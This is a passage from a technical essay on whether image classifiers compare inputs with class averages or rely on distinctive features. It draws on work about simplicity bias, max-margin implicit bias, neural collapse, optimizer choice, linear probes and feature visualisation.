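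One of their smaller experiments bears on whether networks keep several summaries per class. They grouped CIFAR-10 into two broad classes, roughly animals and vehicles, but put birds with the vehicles because birds and ships both tend to have blue backgrounds. One imitation used a single Gaussian for each broad class, and another used ten in total, one for each original class. Training LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the first imitation matched training it on the real images for as many steps as training it on the second did. If the network had next learned to split "animal" into cats, frogs and horses, the ten-Gaussian imitation should have matched for longer. That imitation did give better final accuracy, so the finer division helps eventually.

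Deep networks can be much less accurate when they learn only from the mean and covariance of each class. Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* that removing the higher-order statistics from each class of CIFAR-10's training images lowered test accuracy by up to 65 percentage points.

### Moving one class's average onto another

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained networks on real images and tested them during training on images with altered statistics. If a network classifies by the class means, it should label a cat picture as a dog when the picture has been given the mean of the dog class.

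To make such pictures, they used optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another while moving each point as little as possible. To give cat pictures the mean and covariance of dogs, it replaces each picture x with

A·(x − m_cat) + m_dog

where m_cat and m_dog are the average pictures of the two classes, in pixels, and A is a matrix that converts the cat covariance to the dog covariance. For a single pixel, A would just be the dogs' standard deviation divided by the cats'. A gentler edit adjusts each pixel separately, so that its values across the class follow the target class's distribution, and leaves the relationships between pixels mostly intact. After this edit, a Pekinese dog with goldfish statistics still looks like a Pekinese, though its fur is reddish and the grass behind it a little darker.

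The researchers counted how often a network gave an edited image the label of the target class. Guessing would give 10%, and a network that ignored the edit would score well below that, because it would keep choosing the original class. All the networks scored well above 10% for part of training. With the gentler edit, the effect lasted from roughly step 16 to step 4,096 and peaked around step 512. When the edit changed means and covariances together, ConvNeXt V2 assigned over 40% of the images to the target class after 1,024 steps, out of 65,536 in the whole run. Then the effect faded, and the score often fell below chance. (These step counts aren't comparable with those of Refinetti and colleagues, since most of the networks here used a different training algorithm and began with a very low learning rate.)

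In a companion test, Belrose and colleagues deleted information instead of moving it. They generated images that matched a class's statistics up to a certain order and were otherwise as random as possible. For the simplest version, they drew every pixel independently. People can't recognise such images when they imitate CIFAR-10, even with the covariances included, but the networks could for part of training. Their accuracy peaked earlier and lower on the independent-pixel images than on images with the right covariances. On some datasets, networks early in training were more accurate on the independent-pixel images than on real ones. Accuracy on the generated images later dropped too, but this is weaker evidence than the fading effect of the edits, because a network late in training might fail on strange, speckled images for many reasons.

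Network size had little effect on these curves, but the choice of dataset mattered. On MNIST's digits and a similar dataset of clothing pictures, sensitivity to simple statistics barely declined during training. The researchers think this is because means and covariances are enough to generate realistic digits, and people can read the digits they generated this way.

Of the experiments on training order, the editing test is the most direct test of averages in pixel space. Belrose and colleagues changed the average itself and observed that a normally trained network's answers changed, whereas Refinetti and colleagues had to infer from equal accuracy that networks trained on different data used the same information. The gentler edit, which changed only the averages, is the best evidence for their role, because the figure of over 40% comes from edits that also changed the covariances.

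Even so, a classifier can be sensitive to class averages without comparing images with them. If a classifier applies weights directly to pixels, replacing the cat mean with the dog mean changes its dog-minus-cat score by (w_dog − w_cat)·(m_dog − m_cat). This change is positive for the nearest-mean rule, Fisher's discriminant, and any other weights that give the average dog a higher dog-minus-cat score than the average cat. The test therefore shows that early networks respond to the difference between the class averages, but it can't show that they store those averages.

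The test also doesn't rule out that networks use averages in feature space, because features are non-linear functions of the pixels. In a simple example, each picture has two pixels, each either black (0) or white (1). The pixels are always equal in one class and always opposite in the other. If each combination is equally common within its class, both classes have the same average picture, a uniform grey. But a unit that computes the absolute difference between the two pixels gives 0 for every picture in the first class and 1 for every picture in the second, so a nearest-mean rule on that feature makes no mistakes. A network late in training could therefore make no use of average pictures and still compare images with average feature vectors. In Papyan and colleagues' experiments, the networks' answers came closest to the nearest-mean rule in feature space at the end of training, long after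 the stage at which pixel averages had their greatest effect on Belrose and colleagues' networks.

### Training without the averages

A network may use pixel averages early in training without needing them. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) tested this by altering the training images just enough to give every class the same average image, then training networks from scratch. They also tried equalising the classes' covariances.

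The table shows difficulty on CIFAR-10 images, measured as the area under the learning curve as the training set grows. The images' pixels were first rescaled to a common mean and spread. A higher number means slower learning. Swin V2 is a vision transformer.

| Network | Original images | Equal means | Equal means and covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
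| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |

Equalising the class means slowed learning by 10% to 19% in three of the networks. For ConvNeXt V2, the slowdown was smaller than the measurement uncertainty, although this design had responded strongly to edited means and covariances halfway through its early training. Differences between class averages therefore make learning faster, but the networks can learn to classify without them.

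The surprising 1.67 in the last column means that the images were much easier for ConvNeXt V2 once their means and covariances no longer differed between classes. This happened because the method transforms each class differently. Pixel values have to lie between fixed limits, and each class's transformation stretches those limits in its own way, which leaves a class-specific pattern in the higher-order statistics. After about 16 passes through the data, the network's penalty suddenly dropped below what it reached on the original images. Quirke and Belrose call this "backfiring" and warn against relying on the method. The accidental result favors the distinctive-feature view, because the network picked up a pattern that separates the classes but has nothing to do with what cats or trucks look like.

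### How far the finding extends

In the main critical discussion of this work, *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) largely accept that networks learn simple statistics first, and argue that deep networks succeed because images contain informative higher-order correlations. They call the results with imitation images "somewhat preliminary" and find "several inconsistencies" in how Refinetti and colleagues present the single neuron's learning stages. The inconsistencies make the plot harder to read but don't affect the algebra.

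Batterman and Woodward also present their own evidence from MNIST. They measured how often two white pixels occur a certain distance apart in each digit, did the same for three pixels, and found that triples distinguish digits such as 4 and 7 much better than pairs. But they added up the counts over all positions in the image, which discards the location information that a class mean records. The comparison therefore makes the simple statistics look weaker than they are. Belrose and colleagues generated readable digits from only means, covariances and limits on the pixel values, which shows how much information the positions carry.

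A more serious objection is that averages may not be what causes networks to learn some patterns early. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training, suggests that networks may simply favour frequent patterns, and that nature, or the way people collect data, makes such patterns easy to describe with simple statistics. A blue background would then affect a network early because so many ship photographs have one, not because it changes the average ship picture. Existing experiments can't easily separate these explanations, since a pattern shared by most images of a class usually shifts the class average too.

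Researchers have since found the same order outside image classification. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models stop improving on relationships among a few words while they are still learning relationships among many. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports a similar order in networks that generate images. These results make it less likely that the order is specific to CIFAR-10, though neither paper repeats the editing test on classifiers.

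Class averages probably don't fully explain which images a network learns first. In *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021) trained four network designs on CIFAR-10 and found that they tended to get the same images right at the same stage of training. The order was related to properties of the images such as the strength of their edges and the number of distinct regions. Networks of a single design also agreed when the labels were random, although an earlier study had found no such agreement. With random labels, every class has nearly the same average picture, so closeness to a class average can hardly explain this agreement.

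### How hard examples take over

All the images in a class influence the final layer equally at the first training step, but the harder ones soon have more influence because each image's contribution is weighted by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. With two classes, a cat image whose correct logit leads by 1 has about 40 times the weight of one whose correct logit leads by 5. Doubling all the final layer's weights doubles these leads to 2 and 10, which raises the ratio to about 2,600. Training keeps enlarging the layer's weights because this raises the probability of the correct labels, so the hardest images gradually account for most of each update.

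Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved where this ends for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. Suppose that some flat boundary separates the two classes without errors. Write the label y as +1 or −1 and leave out the bias. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ·log t + a remainder that grows far more slowly

where ŵ is the shortest vector that satisfies y·ŵ·x ≥ 1 for every training example x. This is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest examples. Those nearest examples, called support vectors, determine ŵ completely. The result holds for any starting weights, so the initial step along the class means leaves no trace in the final direction.

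In a training set of ten cats and ten dogs, ears and fur are measured relative to the overall average. Every cat scores 1 for ears. Nine of them score 4 for fur, and a hairless one scores −1. Every dog scores −1 for ears. Nine of them score −4 for fur, and a shaggy one scores 1. The average cat is (1, 3.5), and the first training step points the cat weights in that direction. This classifier relies mainly on fur and gets the hairless cat and the shaggy dog wrong. The maximum-margin weights, ŵ = (1, 0), ignore fur, the feature in which the averages differ most, and classify all 20 animals correctly. ŵ is a weighted sum of the examples in which the hairless cat and the shaggy dog together get four times as much weight as the other 18 animals combined.

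The weights approach the maximum-margin direction slowly. Their distance from it shrinks roughly as 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so halving the distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The penalty falls much faster, roughly as 1/t, and can be tiny while the weights are still changing direction. Soudry and colleagues think this helps explain why training often keeps improving a network after it stops making errors on the training set.

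Everyday training also breaks some of the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes no weight decay. In practice, weight decay stops the weights from growing indefinitely and generally leads to a different classifier. The theorem applies to plain gradient descent, while Adam, a popular algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight, can also lead to a different classifier. The classes must be separable by a flat boundary. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) notes that this is certain when the training examples are linearly independent, but that requires at least as many features as examples, and a ResNet-50 has far fewer features than ImageNet has training images. Soudry and colleagues extend the result to several classes and, under restrictions, to one layer of a deep network. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable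 Data* (2018) notes a counterpart for deep networks whose layers are all linear. Haim and colleagues used a related theorem for some non-linear networks to reconstruct training images.

The argument so far treats the features as fixed. If the earlier layers keep changing, they can remove the conflict between averages and hard examples, and Papyan and colleagues used Soudry and colleagues' theorem to help explain how. Suppose the earlier layers learn to give the hairless cat the same features as the other cats, (1, 4), and the shaggy dog the same features as the other dogs, (−1, −4). No cat is then harder to classify than any other. The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the two points, as does the nearest-mean boundary, and the weights point along the class means again.

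## Whether images of one class merge into one point inside the network

If a network's earlier layers gave every cat image the same features, the average cat, the hardest cat image to classify and every memorized cat image would be the same point, and the final layer would treat them all alike. This happens in the limit called neural collapse, where the features of each class converge to their mean, the class means are evenly spaced, the final layer's weights align with those means, and the network chooses the class with the nearest mean. How close a network gets to that limit depends on the images, the layer and the training algorithm.

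### New images

The tight clusters that Papyan and colleagues found contain only images the networks had trained on. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran ask whether new images join them. They define training collapse as the features of every training image converging to the point for its class as training continues. In strong test collapse, a new image ends up at the point for its correct class. In weak test collapse, it ends up at one of the class points, perhaps the wrong one. Both forms have to hold for training sets of any size. The strong form is therefore unattainable, since a network trained on ten photographs would have to send nearly every new photograph to the right point.

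Hui and colleagues trained ResNets, DenseNets and VGGs on five image datasets and divided the spread within classes by the spread between the class means. On training images this ratio usually fell close to zero, meaning that images of one class nearly merged into one point, but not for VGG on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. On test images it stayed well above zero for every combination of network and dataset. When they trained a ResNet-18 on more CIFAR-10 images, the test images clustered more tightly and the training images less tightly.

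Researchers disagree about whether collapse stops at the training set. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), cited in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023), found collapse on new images and even on new classes. Hui and colleagues reply that this work doesn't demonstrate collapse with a training set of fixed size, so part of the dispute is about what counts as collapse.

The absence of collapse on test images is weaker evidence against the average view than it may seem. The nearest-mean rule labels a new cat correctly as long as it lies closer to the cat mean than to any other class mean. But new cats lie at different distances from the cat mean, so the network doesn't represent them all as the same average cat.

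Hui and colleagues also argue that complete test collapse would make a network's features nearly useless for other tasks. Suppose a network learns to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five, and every image lands on one of two points. A second classifier that uses these features can name only one kind of image per point, so it can get at most two of the ten kinds right, or 20%. To test a milder version of this, they trained a ResNet-18 to separate four kinds of CIFAR-10 animals from four kinds of vehicles, saved copies during training, and trained each copy further to name all eight kinds. Copies whose training images had collapsed more did worse on the new task. But those copies had probably also trained for longer, so the result doesn't show that collapse caused the worse performance.

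### Groups that survive inside a class

Yang and colleagues ran a similar test and seem to have got the opposite result. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as cats with ships and planes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels. The features collapsed towards five evenly spaced points. Inside each cluster, though, images of the same original class stayed closer together than images of different classes, even after 1,000 passes through the data.

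They then tried to recover the original classes from the features alone. They reduced the features of each merged class to two dimensions, split the images into two groups with a standard clustering method, and used the ten resulting groups as labels for a linear classifier on the original features. This classifier got over 93% of CIFAR-10's test images right, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Because the groups have no names, the researchers tried every way of matching them to the original classes and reported the best result. Choosing the best match can't explain the high accuracy, because a random split of each merged class would get only about half of the images right.

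A class can collapse by the usual measure and still keep this structure, because the measure compares the spread within classes to the spread between them. Suppose two merged classes have means 10 apart in feature space. One of them contains cats and ships, whose means are 0.1 apart, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.01. The variance within that class is then about 0.0026 and the variance between the classes is 25, a ratio of roughly 1 to 10,000. But the cats and ships are still ten standard deviations apart, so a linear classifier can separate them almost perfectly by giving a large weight to the small difference between them.

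The mean of the cat-and-ship class lies between a cluster of cats and a cluster of ships and resembles neither. Probably no single visual property distinguishes cats and ships from everything else. To separate this class from planes and dogs, the network has to tell cats from dogs and ships from planes, so it presumably learns cat features and ship features separately and then maps both kinds of image to nearly the same point.

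If this explanation is right, natural classes should keep less structure, because their members share useful features. Yang and colleagues found this when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100's 20 official groups of five related classes each. Bicycles mixed with motorcycles but stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains, and crabs mixed with lobsters. When they merged the 100 classes at random instead, the original classes separated much better.

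Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, show a natural class merging inside a network. They plotted test images at successive layers of a ResNet-50 trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures. The class "bag" contains purses with high handles as well as clutches and satchels without them, and training doesn't reward the network for separating the two kinds. They formed two widely separated clusters up to layer 49 of 177, touched by about layer 91, and seemed to form a single cluster near the end.

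But ordinary labels don't always produce one clump per class. In *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks*, Jamroż and Kurdziel (2023) fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the features of each class in CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet. In the deeper layers of two ResNets, the classes fell into two types. Images in one type lay in much denser regions of feature space than images in the other, but were no closer to one another on average. Jamroż and Kurdziel suggest that the denser classes consist of several compact clumps with gaps between them. They inferred this from the overall shape of the distributions, because their estimates of the number of clumps were too fragile to report.

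That picture fits a classifier that uses several prototypes per class, or many examples, better than one that uses a single average. It may not apply to all networks. Jamroż and Kurdziel didn't find the two types in a plain convolutional network, which lacks the shortcut connections of a ResNet. Yang and colleagues likewise found hidden subclasses in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGG, which also lacks shortcuts.

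### Class means without a common appearance

The images of a class can also merge into one point when they have nothing visible in common, as in the networks that Zhu and colleagues trained on random labels.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that both the appearance of images and their labels affect how features cluster. They randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two labels and trained a network on the resulting 20. Early in training, the features formed ten clusters, one for each real class, because nothing visible distinguishes one random half of the cats from the other. The features later moved towards 20 clusters, but the two halves of each class stayed closer to each other than to other classes.

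The network must have separated the two halves of the cats by memorising which image had which label. Each half then had its own mean, although both halves contained the same sort of cat. A nearest-mean rule could match the network's answers on all of these training images, but it would be useless for predicting the label of a new cat. Resemblance between the images can't explain this later split, though it may explain the first ten clusters.

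### From layer to layer

In *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022) also looked for the nearest-mean rule before the final layer of ResNets. They computed the class means of the training images at several depths, assigned each image to the class with the nearest mean at that depth, and counted how often this differed from the network's final answer. The disagreement fell with depth on both training and test images.

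They also tried to make the agreement appear in earlier layers by penalising the distance between an image's features and its class mean in the middle layers. This raised test accuracy from 54.11% to 56.65% on STL-10, but only from 99.61% to 99.69% on MNIST. Pulling images towards their class averages inside the network therefore doesn't hurt accuracy on these datasets and may improve it.

Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, found that images of one class draw together well before the end of the network. They called a layer collapsed if less than about 20% of the total variance lay within classes, a much looser standard than the original one. In fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, every layer past a certain depth met this standard. From that depth on, the nearest-mean rule was as accurate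 as the whole network. The class means were most evenly spaced in the deepest layers.

The collapse may spread from later layers to earlier ones during training. In a preliminary experiment on 1,000 MNIST digits, Hui and colleagues found that the last hidden layer of a small network collapsed first and most completely, while the first layer collapsed least.

*Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023) interprets vanishing disagreement between the network and a nearest-mean rule in a hidden layer as a sign that the classifier's behaviour simplifies to that rule. This fairly describes the network's answers but not how it computes them. Instead of measuring distances to the class means in that layer, the network passes the activations to further layers, which apply their own weights.

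The network separates cats from dogs mostly in the layers before the collapse, where the classes don't behave much like fixed averages. Hoyt and Owen followed cars and trucks, which networks often confuse, through a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. At each layer, they found the direction along which car images varied most and measured where trucks fell along it. At layer 30, trucks tended to lie on the same side as cars, but by layer 46 they lay on the opposite side. Planes and ships showed no such reversal. The network seems to have specifically pushed apart two classes that look alike, as the distinctive-feature view would predict.

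By the last layers, most pairs of classes were nearly at right angles, roughly as neural collapse predicts. The final arrangement therefore doesn't show that trucks were harder than planes to separate from cars. Many classes also formed long ellipsoids stretching towards the origin instead of round clusters. Images in such a class differ mainly in their distance from the origin along the class's direction, which affects their logits even if it doesn't change their labels.

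### The choice of training algorithm

Zhu and colleagues observed collapse with three training algorithms and concluded that it doesn't depend on the algorithm. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, based on about 3,900 training runs on small ResNet and VGG networks. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam usually led towards collapse, but AdamW, a variant of Adam that Zhu and colleagues hadn't tested, did not.

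The two algorithms differ in how they apply weight decay. Adam adds the decay to the gradient and then rescales the result separately for each weight. AdamW rescales only the gradient of the cross-entropy and shrinks the weights in a separate step. To see why this matters, add up the final-layer weights of all the classes:

S = w_1 + … + w_C

Under full collapse S is zero, because the weights align with the centred means, which add up to zero. Plain gradient descent leaves S unchanged, because the probabilities add up to 1 and so the changes that a training image makes to the weights of the different classes cancel. Weight decay multiplies S by a number slightly below 1 at every step, so S shrinks exponentially to zero.

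Rescaling the changes stops them from cancelling out. In the extreme case, the algorithm keeps only the sign of each change. With ten classes, a feature found mainly in cats then gets +1 for the cat weight and −1 for each of the other nine, which adds up to −8 instead of 0. With AdamW's separate decay, S grows until the decay balances this drift and never returns to zero. Adam's version of the decay can eventually reverse the sign of some changes and bring S back to zero. Zhao and colleagues prove both results for a simplified setting in which the features have already collapsed and training changes only the final weights.

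But S has no effect on the network's answers, because adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves the differences between logits unchanged. Part of AdamW's failure to collapse may therefore have no effect on the classifier's answers. Measurements from Zhao and colleagues support this possibility. In the table, zero means full collapse. The first three rows come from a ResNet trained on Fashion-MNIST with one common setup, and the last three come from each algorithm's best-aligned run with over 99% training accuracy.

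| | Spread within classes | Departure from even spacing | Misalignment of weights and means |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, common setup | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Adam, common setup | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW, common setup | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| SGD, best-aligned run | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Adam, best-aligned run | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AdamW, best-aligned run | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

In its best-aligned run, AdamW produced tighter and more evenly spaced clusters than the other two optimizers, and only its weights were misaligned. Zhao and colleagues call this state partial neural collapse. The misalignment measure compares the raw weights with centred class means, so a vector shared by all the classes' weights would raise it. But in the common setup AdamW's clusters were also looser, which a shared vector in the weights can't explain directly.

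The algorithm therefore matters, which is consistent with the proof by Zhu and colleagues. They located the lowest points of a penalty that includes weight decay, whereas AdamW applies its decay outside the penalty and so needn't reach those points. Zhao and colleagues also blended the two forms of decay in different proportions on MNIST. As they moved from AdamW towards Adam, collapse steadily increased but accuracy on new images hardly changed, so collapse wasn't necessary for these networks to classify well. Preliminary tests with vision transformers mostly showed the same pattern.

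One of their side remarks matters more for the average view. They left agreement with the nearest-mean rule out of their main results because it appeared whenever training accuracy approached 100%, whether or not the network showed the other features of collapse. This is almost inevitable on training images, because a network that labels every image correctly agrees with the rule wherever the rule is also correct, and moderately well-separated clusters are enough for the rule to be correct. Agreement on test images, which Papyan and colleagues counted, is more informative, especially on images the network gets wrong.

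### What linear probes can show

Hoyt and Owen describe Alain and Bengio's observation that linear probes (linear classifiers trained on a layer's activations) often become more accurate at deeper layers of a network. A later layer can't contain more information about the image than the layer before it, but it arranges that information in a way a linear classifier can use more easily. In Hoyt and Owen's VGG network, probe accuracy on test images rose until about the middle of the network and then improved little.

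An accurate probe doesn't by itself show that the network has a concept of "cat" at that layer, or even an average cat. *LEACE*, a 2023 paper by Belrose and others on removing information from networks, proves that a linear probe can achieve a lower penalty than the best constant guess if and only if the classes don't all have the same mean.

One direction of the proof uses the fact that the cross-entropy is convex in the logits, which means that the average penalty over several sets of logits is at least the penalty at their average. For a probe with weights W and biases b, and for the images of any class c,

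average penalty of (W·h + b) ≥ penalty of (W·μ_c + b)

If every class has the same mean μ, the right-hand side is the penalty for giving every image the same logits, W·μ + b, so a constant guess is at least as good as the probe. If the class means differ, a probe can beat the best constant guess, which gives each class a probability equal to its share of the images, π_c. Starting from that guess, the first training step changes the weights of class c by η·π_c·(μ_c − μ_all), where η is the learning rate and μ_all is the average over all images. This change is nonzero for any class whose mean differs from μ_all, and a small enough step lowers the penalty.

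The theorem is about the penalty, not accuracy. Suppose a single feature equals 1 in 90% of cats and −9 in the rest, and equals −1 in 90% of dogs and 9 in the rest. Both means are zero, so the nearest-mean rule can't tell cats from dogs, and a probe trained with cross-entropy learns nothing. Yet the rule "cat if the feature is above zero" is right 90% of the time.

A successful probe shows that at least one class mean differs from the others. It doesn't show that the network compares anything with those means or uses the difference. The means can differ even in a network with random weights, because cat and dog photographs differ on average in colour or brightness.

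Comparing two kinds of probe reveals a little more. A mean-difference probe uses the difference between the class means as its weights, while training a probe can find better ones. In the earlier example of fur and ears, the mean-difference probe has the same weights as the nearest-mean rule, but a trained probe with enough data would approach Fisher's discriminant, which makes fewer errors. In a fully collapsed layer, the two probes' weights would point in the same direction. If they differ in direction, the layer contains useful information that the class means don't capture, but the network may rely on either direction or on neither.

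Researchers can test this by changing the activations at one layer, letting the remaining layers run as usual, and seeing whether the answer changes. The change must be one for which the nearest-mean rule and Fisher's rule give different answers. Suppose the average cat has 10 for fur and 3 for ears. Lowering the ears to 1 moves it to the dog mean, where both rules give "dog", so this change can't tell them apart. Raising the fur from 10 to 15 and leaving the ears at 3 can. The nearest-mean score doesn't depend on fur, so it stays at 2, on the cat side, while Fisher's score falls from 2.67 to −0.67, which gives "dog". If the later layers also switched to "dog", they couldn't be using the plain nearest-mean rule at that layer.

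### Different computations can end in the same collapse

Interventions on a layer show how later layers use its features, but not how earlier layers produced them. A network might have only one feature, an ear detector that outputs 1 for pointed ears and 0 for anything else. If every cat in the training set has visible pointed ears and no dog does, all the cats map to 1 and all the dogs to 0. Collapse is then complete, and the nearest-mean rule matches every answer the network gives on those images. The "average cat" in this feature space is the number 1, which carries no information about fur, legs or body shape. A network that compared each photograph with a detailed average of whole cats could map the same images to the same two points.

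Hui and colleagues use a construction to show that weak test collapse is possible, and it also shows that collapse doesn't reveal how a classifier decides. Layers added to any trained classifier can convert its decision into a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the chosen class. The extended network labels every image as before, but its new features take only one value per class, so even new images collapse perfectly. This happens whether the original classifier used ears, an average picture or the closest memorized photograph.

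To tell whether a network detects a cat's ears or compares the image with an average whole cat, researchers have to change the photographs. Covering the ears would stop an ear detector from working, but most of the cat would still be visible to compare with the average.

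## What images made to excite a class output look like

Unlike covering a cat's ears, feature visualisation doesn't require a guess about what a network uses. Researchers start with an image of random noise and adjust its pixels to make the cat logit as high as possible. The result might be expected to look like an average cat if the network compares images with one, or like a jumble of ears and whiskers if it relies on distinctive features. Researchers have published both kinds of picture, and much of the difference comes from how they made them.

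### From noise to a picture

The method uses the same calculation as training but swaps what stays fixed. Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights, while feature visualisation holds the weights fixed and changes the image. With x_t for the image after t steps, a for the logit and ε for the step size, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write each step as

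x_{t+1} = x_t + ε · ∂a/∂x_t

The last term is the gradient, which gives how much the logit changes for a small change in each pixel value. A typical run takes several hundred steps.

In a linear classifier on raw pixels, the gradient of a class output is always that class's weights, so each step adds more of the same template, such as the two-headed horse, to the starting noise. In a deep network, the gradient also depends on the current image, so each step builds on the changes made in earlier steps.

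Without further constraints, this procedure gives pictures that people can't recognise. One image in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues looks like coloured static, yet the network labels it a bell pepper. To get something recognisable, researchers add a penalty R for images that look unnatural:

x_{t+1} = x_t + ε₁ · ∂a/∂x_t − ε₂ · ∂R/∂x_t

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) sorts such constraints into three families. The first suppresses fine-grained noise, for example by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image slightly at each step. The second randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up. The third uses a model of what real images look like, such as a separate network that generates pictures, and searches only among the images that model can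 produce.

Researchers must also choose between maximising the logit and maximising the probability. Olah and colleagues got better-looking pictures with logits. But a high cat logit doesn't guarantee the answer "cat", because the same image may raise other logits even more. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of two similar antelopes: an image made for "hartebeest" is likely to excite "impala" strongly too. Maximising the logarithm of the probability avoids this. With z for the logits and p for the probabilities, its gradient is

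∂z_cat/∂x − (p_1 · ∂z_1/∂x + … + p_C · ∂z_C/∂x)

The part in brackets removes whatever would raise all the logits together. An image made to maximize a single logit can contain patterns that don't help distinguish cats from other classes, especially if all the classes' final weights share a component, as they can after training with AdamW.

### Why a maximum is not a mean

Suppose that a network has collapsed completely and decides exactly by the nearest class mean. In the example with cats, dogs, trucks and planes, the global mean was 5 for fur and 1 for ears, and the average cat had 10 and 3. The cat weights then point along the difference, (5, 2), and the cat logit rises without limit in that direction. Three times as far from the global mean as the average cat, the features are

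(5, 1) + 3 · (5, 2) = (20, 7)

Even with a pure nearest-mean classifier, an image made to excite the cat output would be a caricature, such as an animal with twice the fur of the average cat and ears more than twice as pointed.

The direction of the exaggeration could still be informative. Fisher's weights for telling cats from dogs were (−0.67, 2.67). Adding three times these weights to the midpoint between the two species, (10, 2), gives (8, 10), an animal with slightly less fur than the average cat and enormous ears. Comparing the feature vector of a finished visualisation with the class means could show which kind of exaggeration it contains. But the procedure can't set a real network's features freely, because some combinations may not correspond to any image it can reach.

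An image made to maximize a class score will match the class's mean feature vector only if the score peaks there. This can happen in the networks that Koromilas and colleagues trained with all vectors scaled to length one, because each class's logit is highest at that class's own vector. Even in those networks, many different images could share that feature vector, so the image needn't look like an average cat.

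You also can't learn much about the rest of a function from its maximum. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove several results of this kind, one of which has a simple two-pixel version. Each pixel ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One unit outputs the left pixel's value, and another outputs 1 minus the right pixel's value. An image with a white left pixel and a black right one gives both units their maximum of 1, and the reverse image gives both their minimum of 0. But an all-white image makes the first unit output 1 and the second output 0. Two units can therefore share the same maximizing and minimizing images and still respond in opposite ways to a third image.

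Likewise, if a visualisation of a cat contains both fur and ears, the logit may depend on the fur, the ears or their combination. Geirhos and colleagues prove that a function's highest and lowest points can't guarantee useful predictions for neural networks in general, even if the user knows that the function is convex. They acknowledge that these are worst cases; trained networks may be easier to predict.

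### The blurred cat and the repeated ostrich

A blurred cat face is probably the most famous picture that seems to show a prototype. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a nine-layer network on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. One unit responded to cat faces, and the image that maximised its output, for a fixed overall brightness, looked like a blurry cat.

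The unit distinguished cat faces from other pictures with 74.8% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no". A human-face unit in the same network reached 81.7%. When the researchers removed training images in which a face detector found faces, the best unit's accuracy on human faces fell to 72.5%, so the network had learned something from those images.

The cat face is weak evidence about classifiers because Le and colleagues' network wasn't trained to classify. It was trained to reconstruct its input from a small number of active features, whether or not those features separate any classes. The result shows that a network can develop a unit for something that looks like a typical cat face, but not that training on labels would produce such a unit.

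In 2013, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman produced images to excite the class outputs of an ImageNet classifier. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) describes a common flaw of such images, which is that they repeat recognisable fragments that don't fit together, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. These fragments look like what the distinctive-feature view predicts. The network may have learned that the head identifies an ostrich without learning how it joins the body.

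The procedure could also explain the extra heads. A single gradient step can both strengthen the ostrich already in the picture and start drawing another elsewhere. In a later survey, Nguyen and colleagues point out that adding parts is easy when every pixel changes separately, but arranging them into a whole requires coordinated changes across the image. The extra heads also don't show whether the network learned a head detector or an average of ostrich features, since repetition could raise the logit in both cases, as with the bicycle wheels.

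### Arms, faces and missing birds

In 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka of Google published images made for the class "dumbbell". The dumbbells had muscular arms attached, presumably because many of the training photographs showed people lifting dumbbells. The arms show that a class output can respond to something outside the object but, like the fingers around the tench, they don't show whether the network learned an average.

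Some images made to excite a class leave out features one would expect. In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) used a ResNet-18 to make images for "academic gown" and "mortarboard", the flat cap worn at graduations. The gown image contained a prominent face, but the mortarboard image had only a faint one. They predicted that a face would push photographs of mortarboards towards "academic gown". The network correctly classified 92.3% of mortarboard photographs without a face and gave "academic gown" an average probability of 0.05. For those with a face, accuracy fell to 70.5% and that probability rose to 0.25, although none of the photographs contained a gown.

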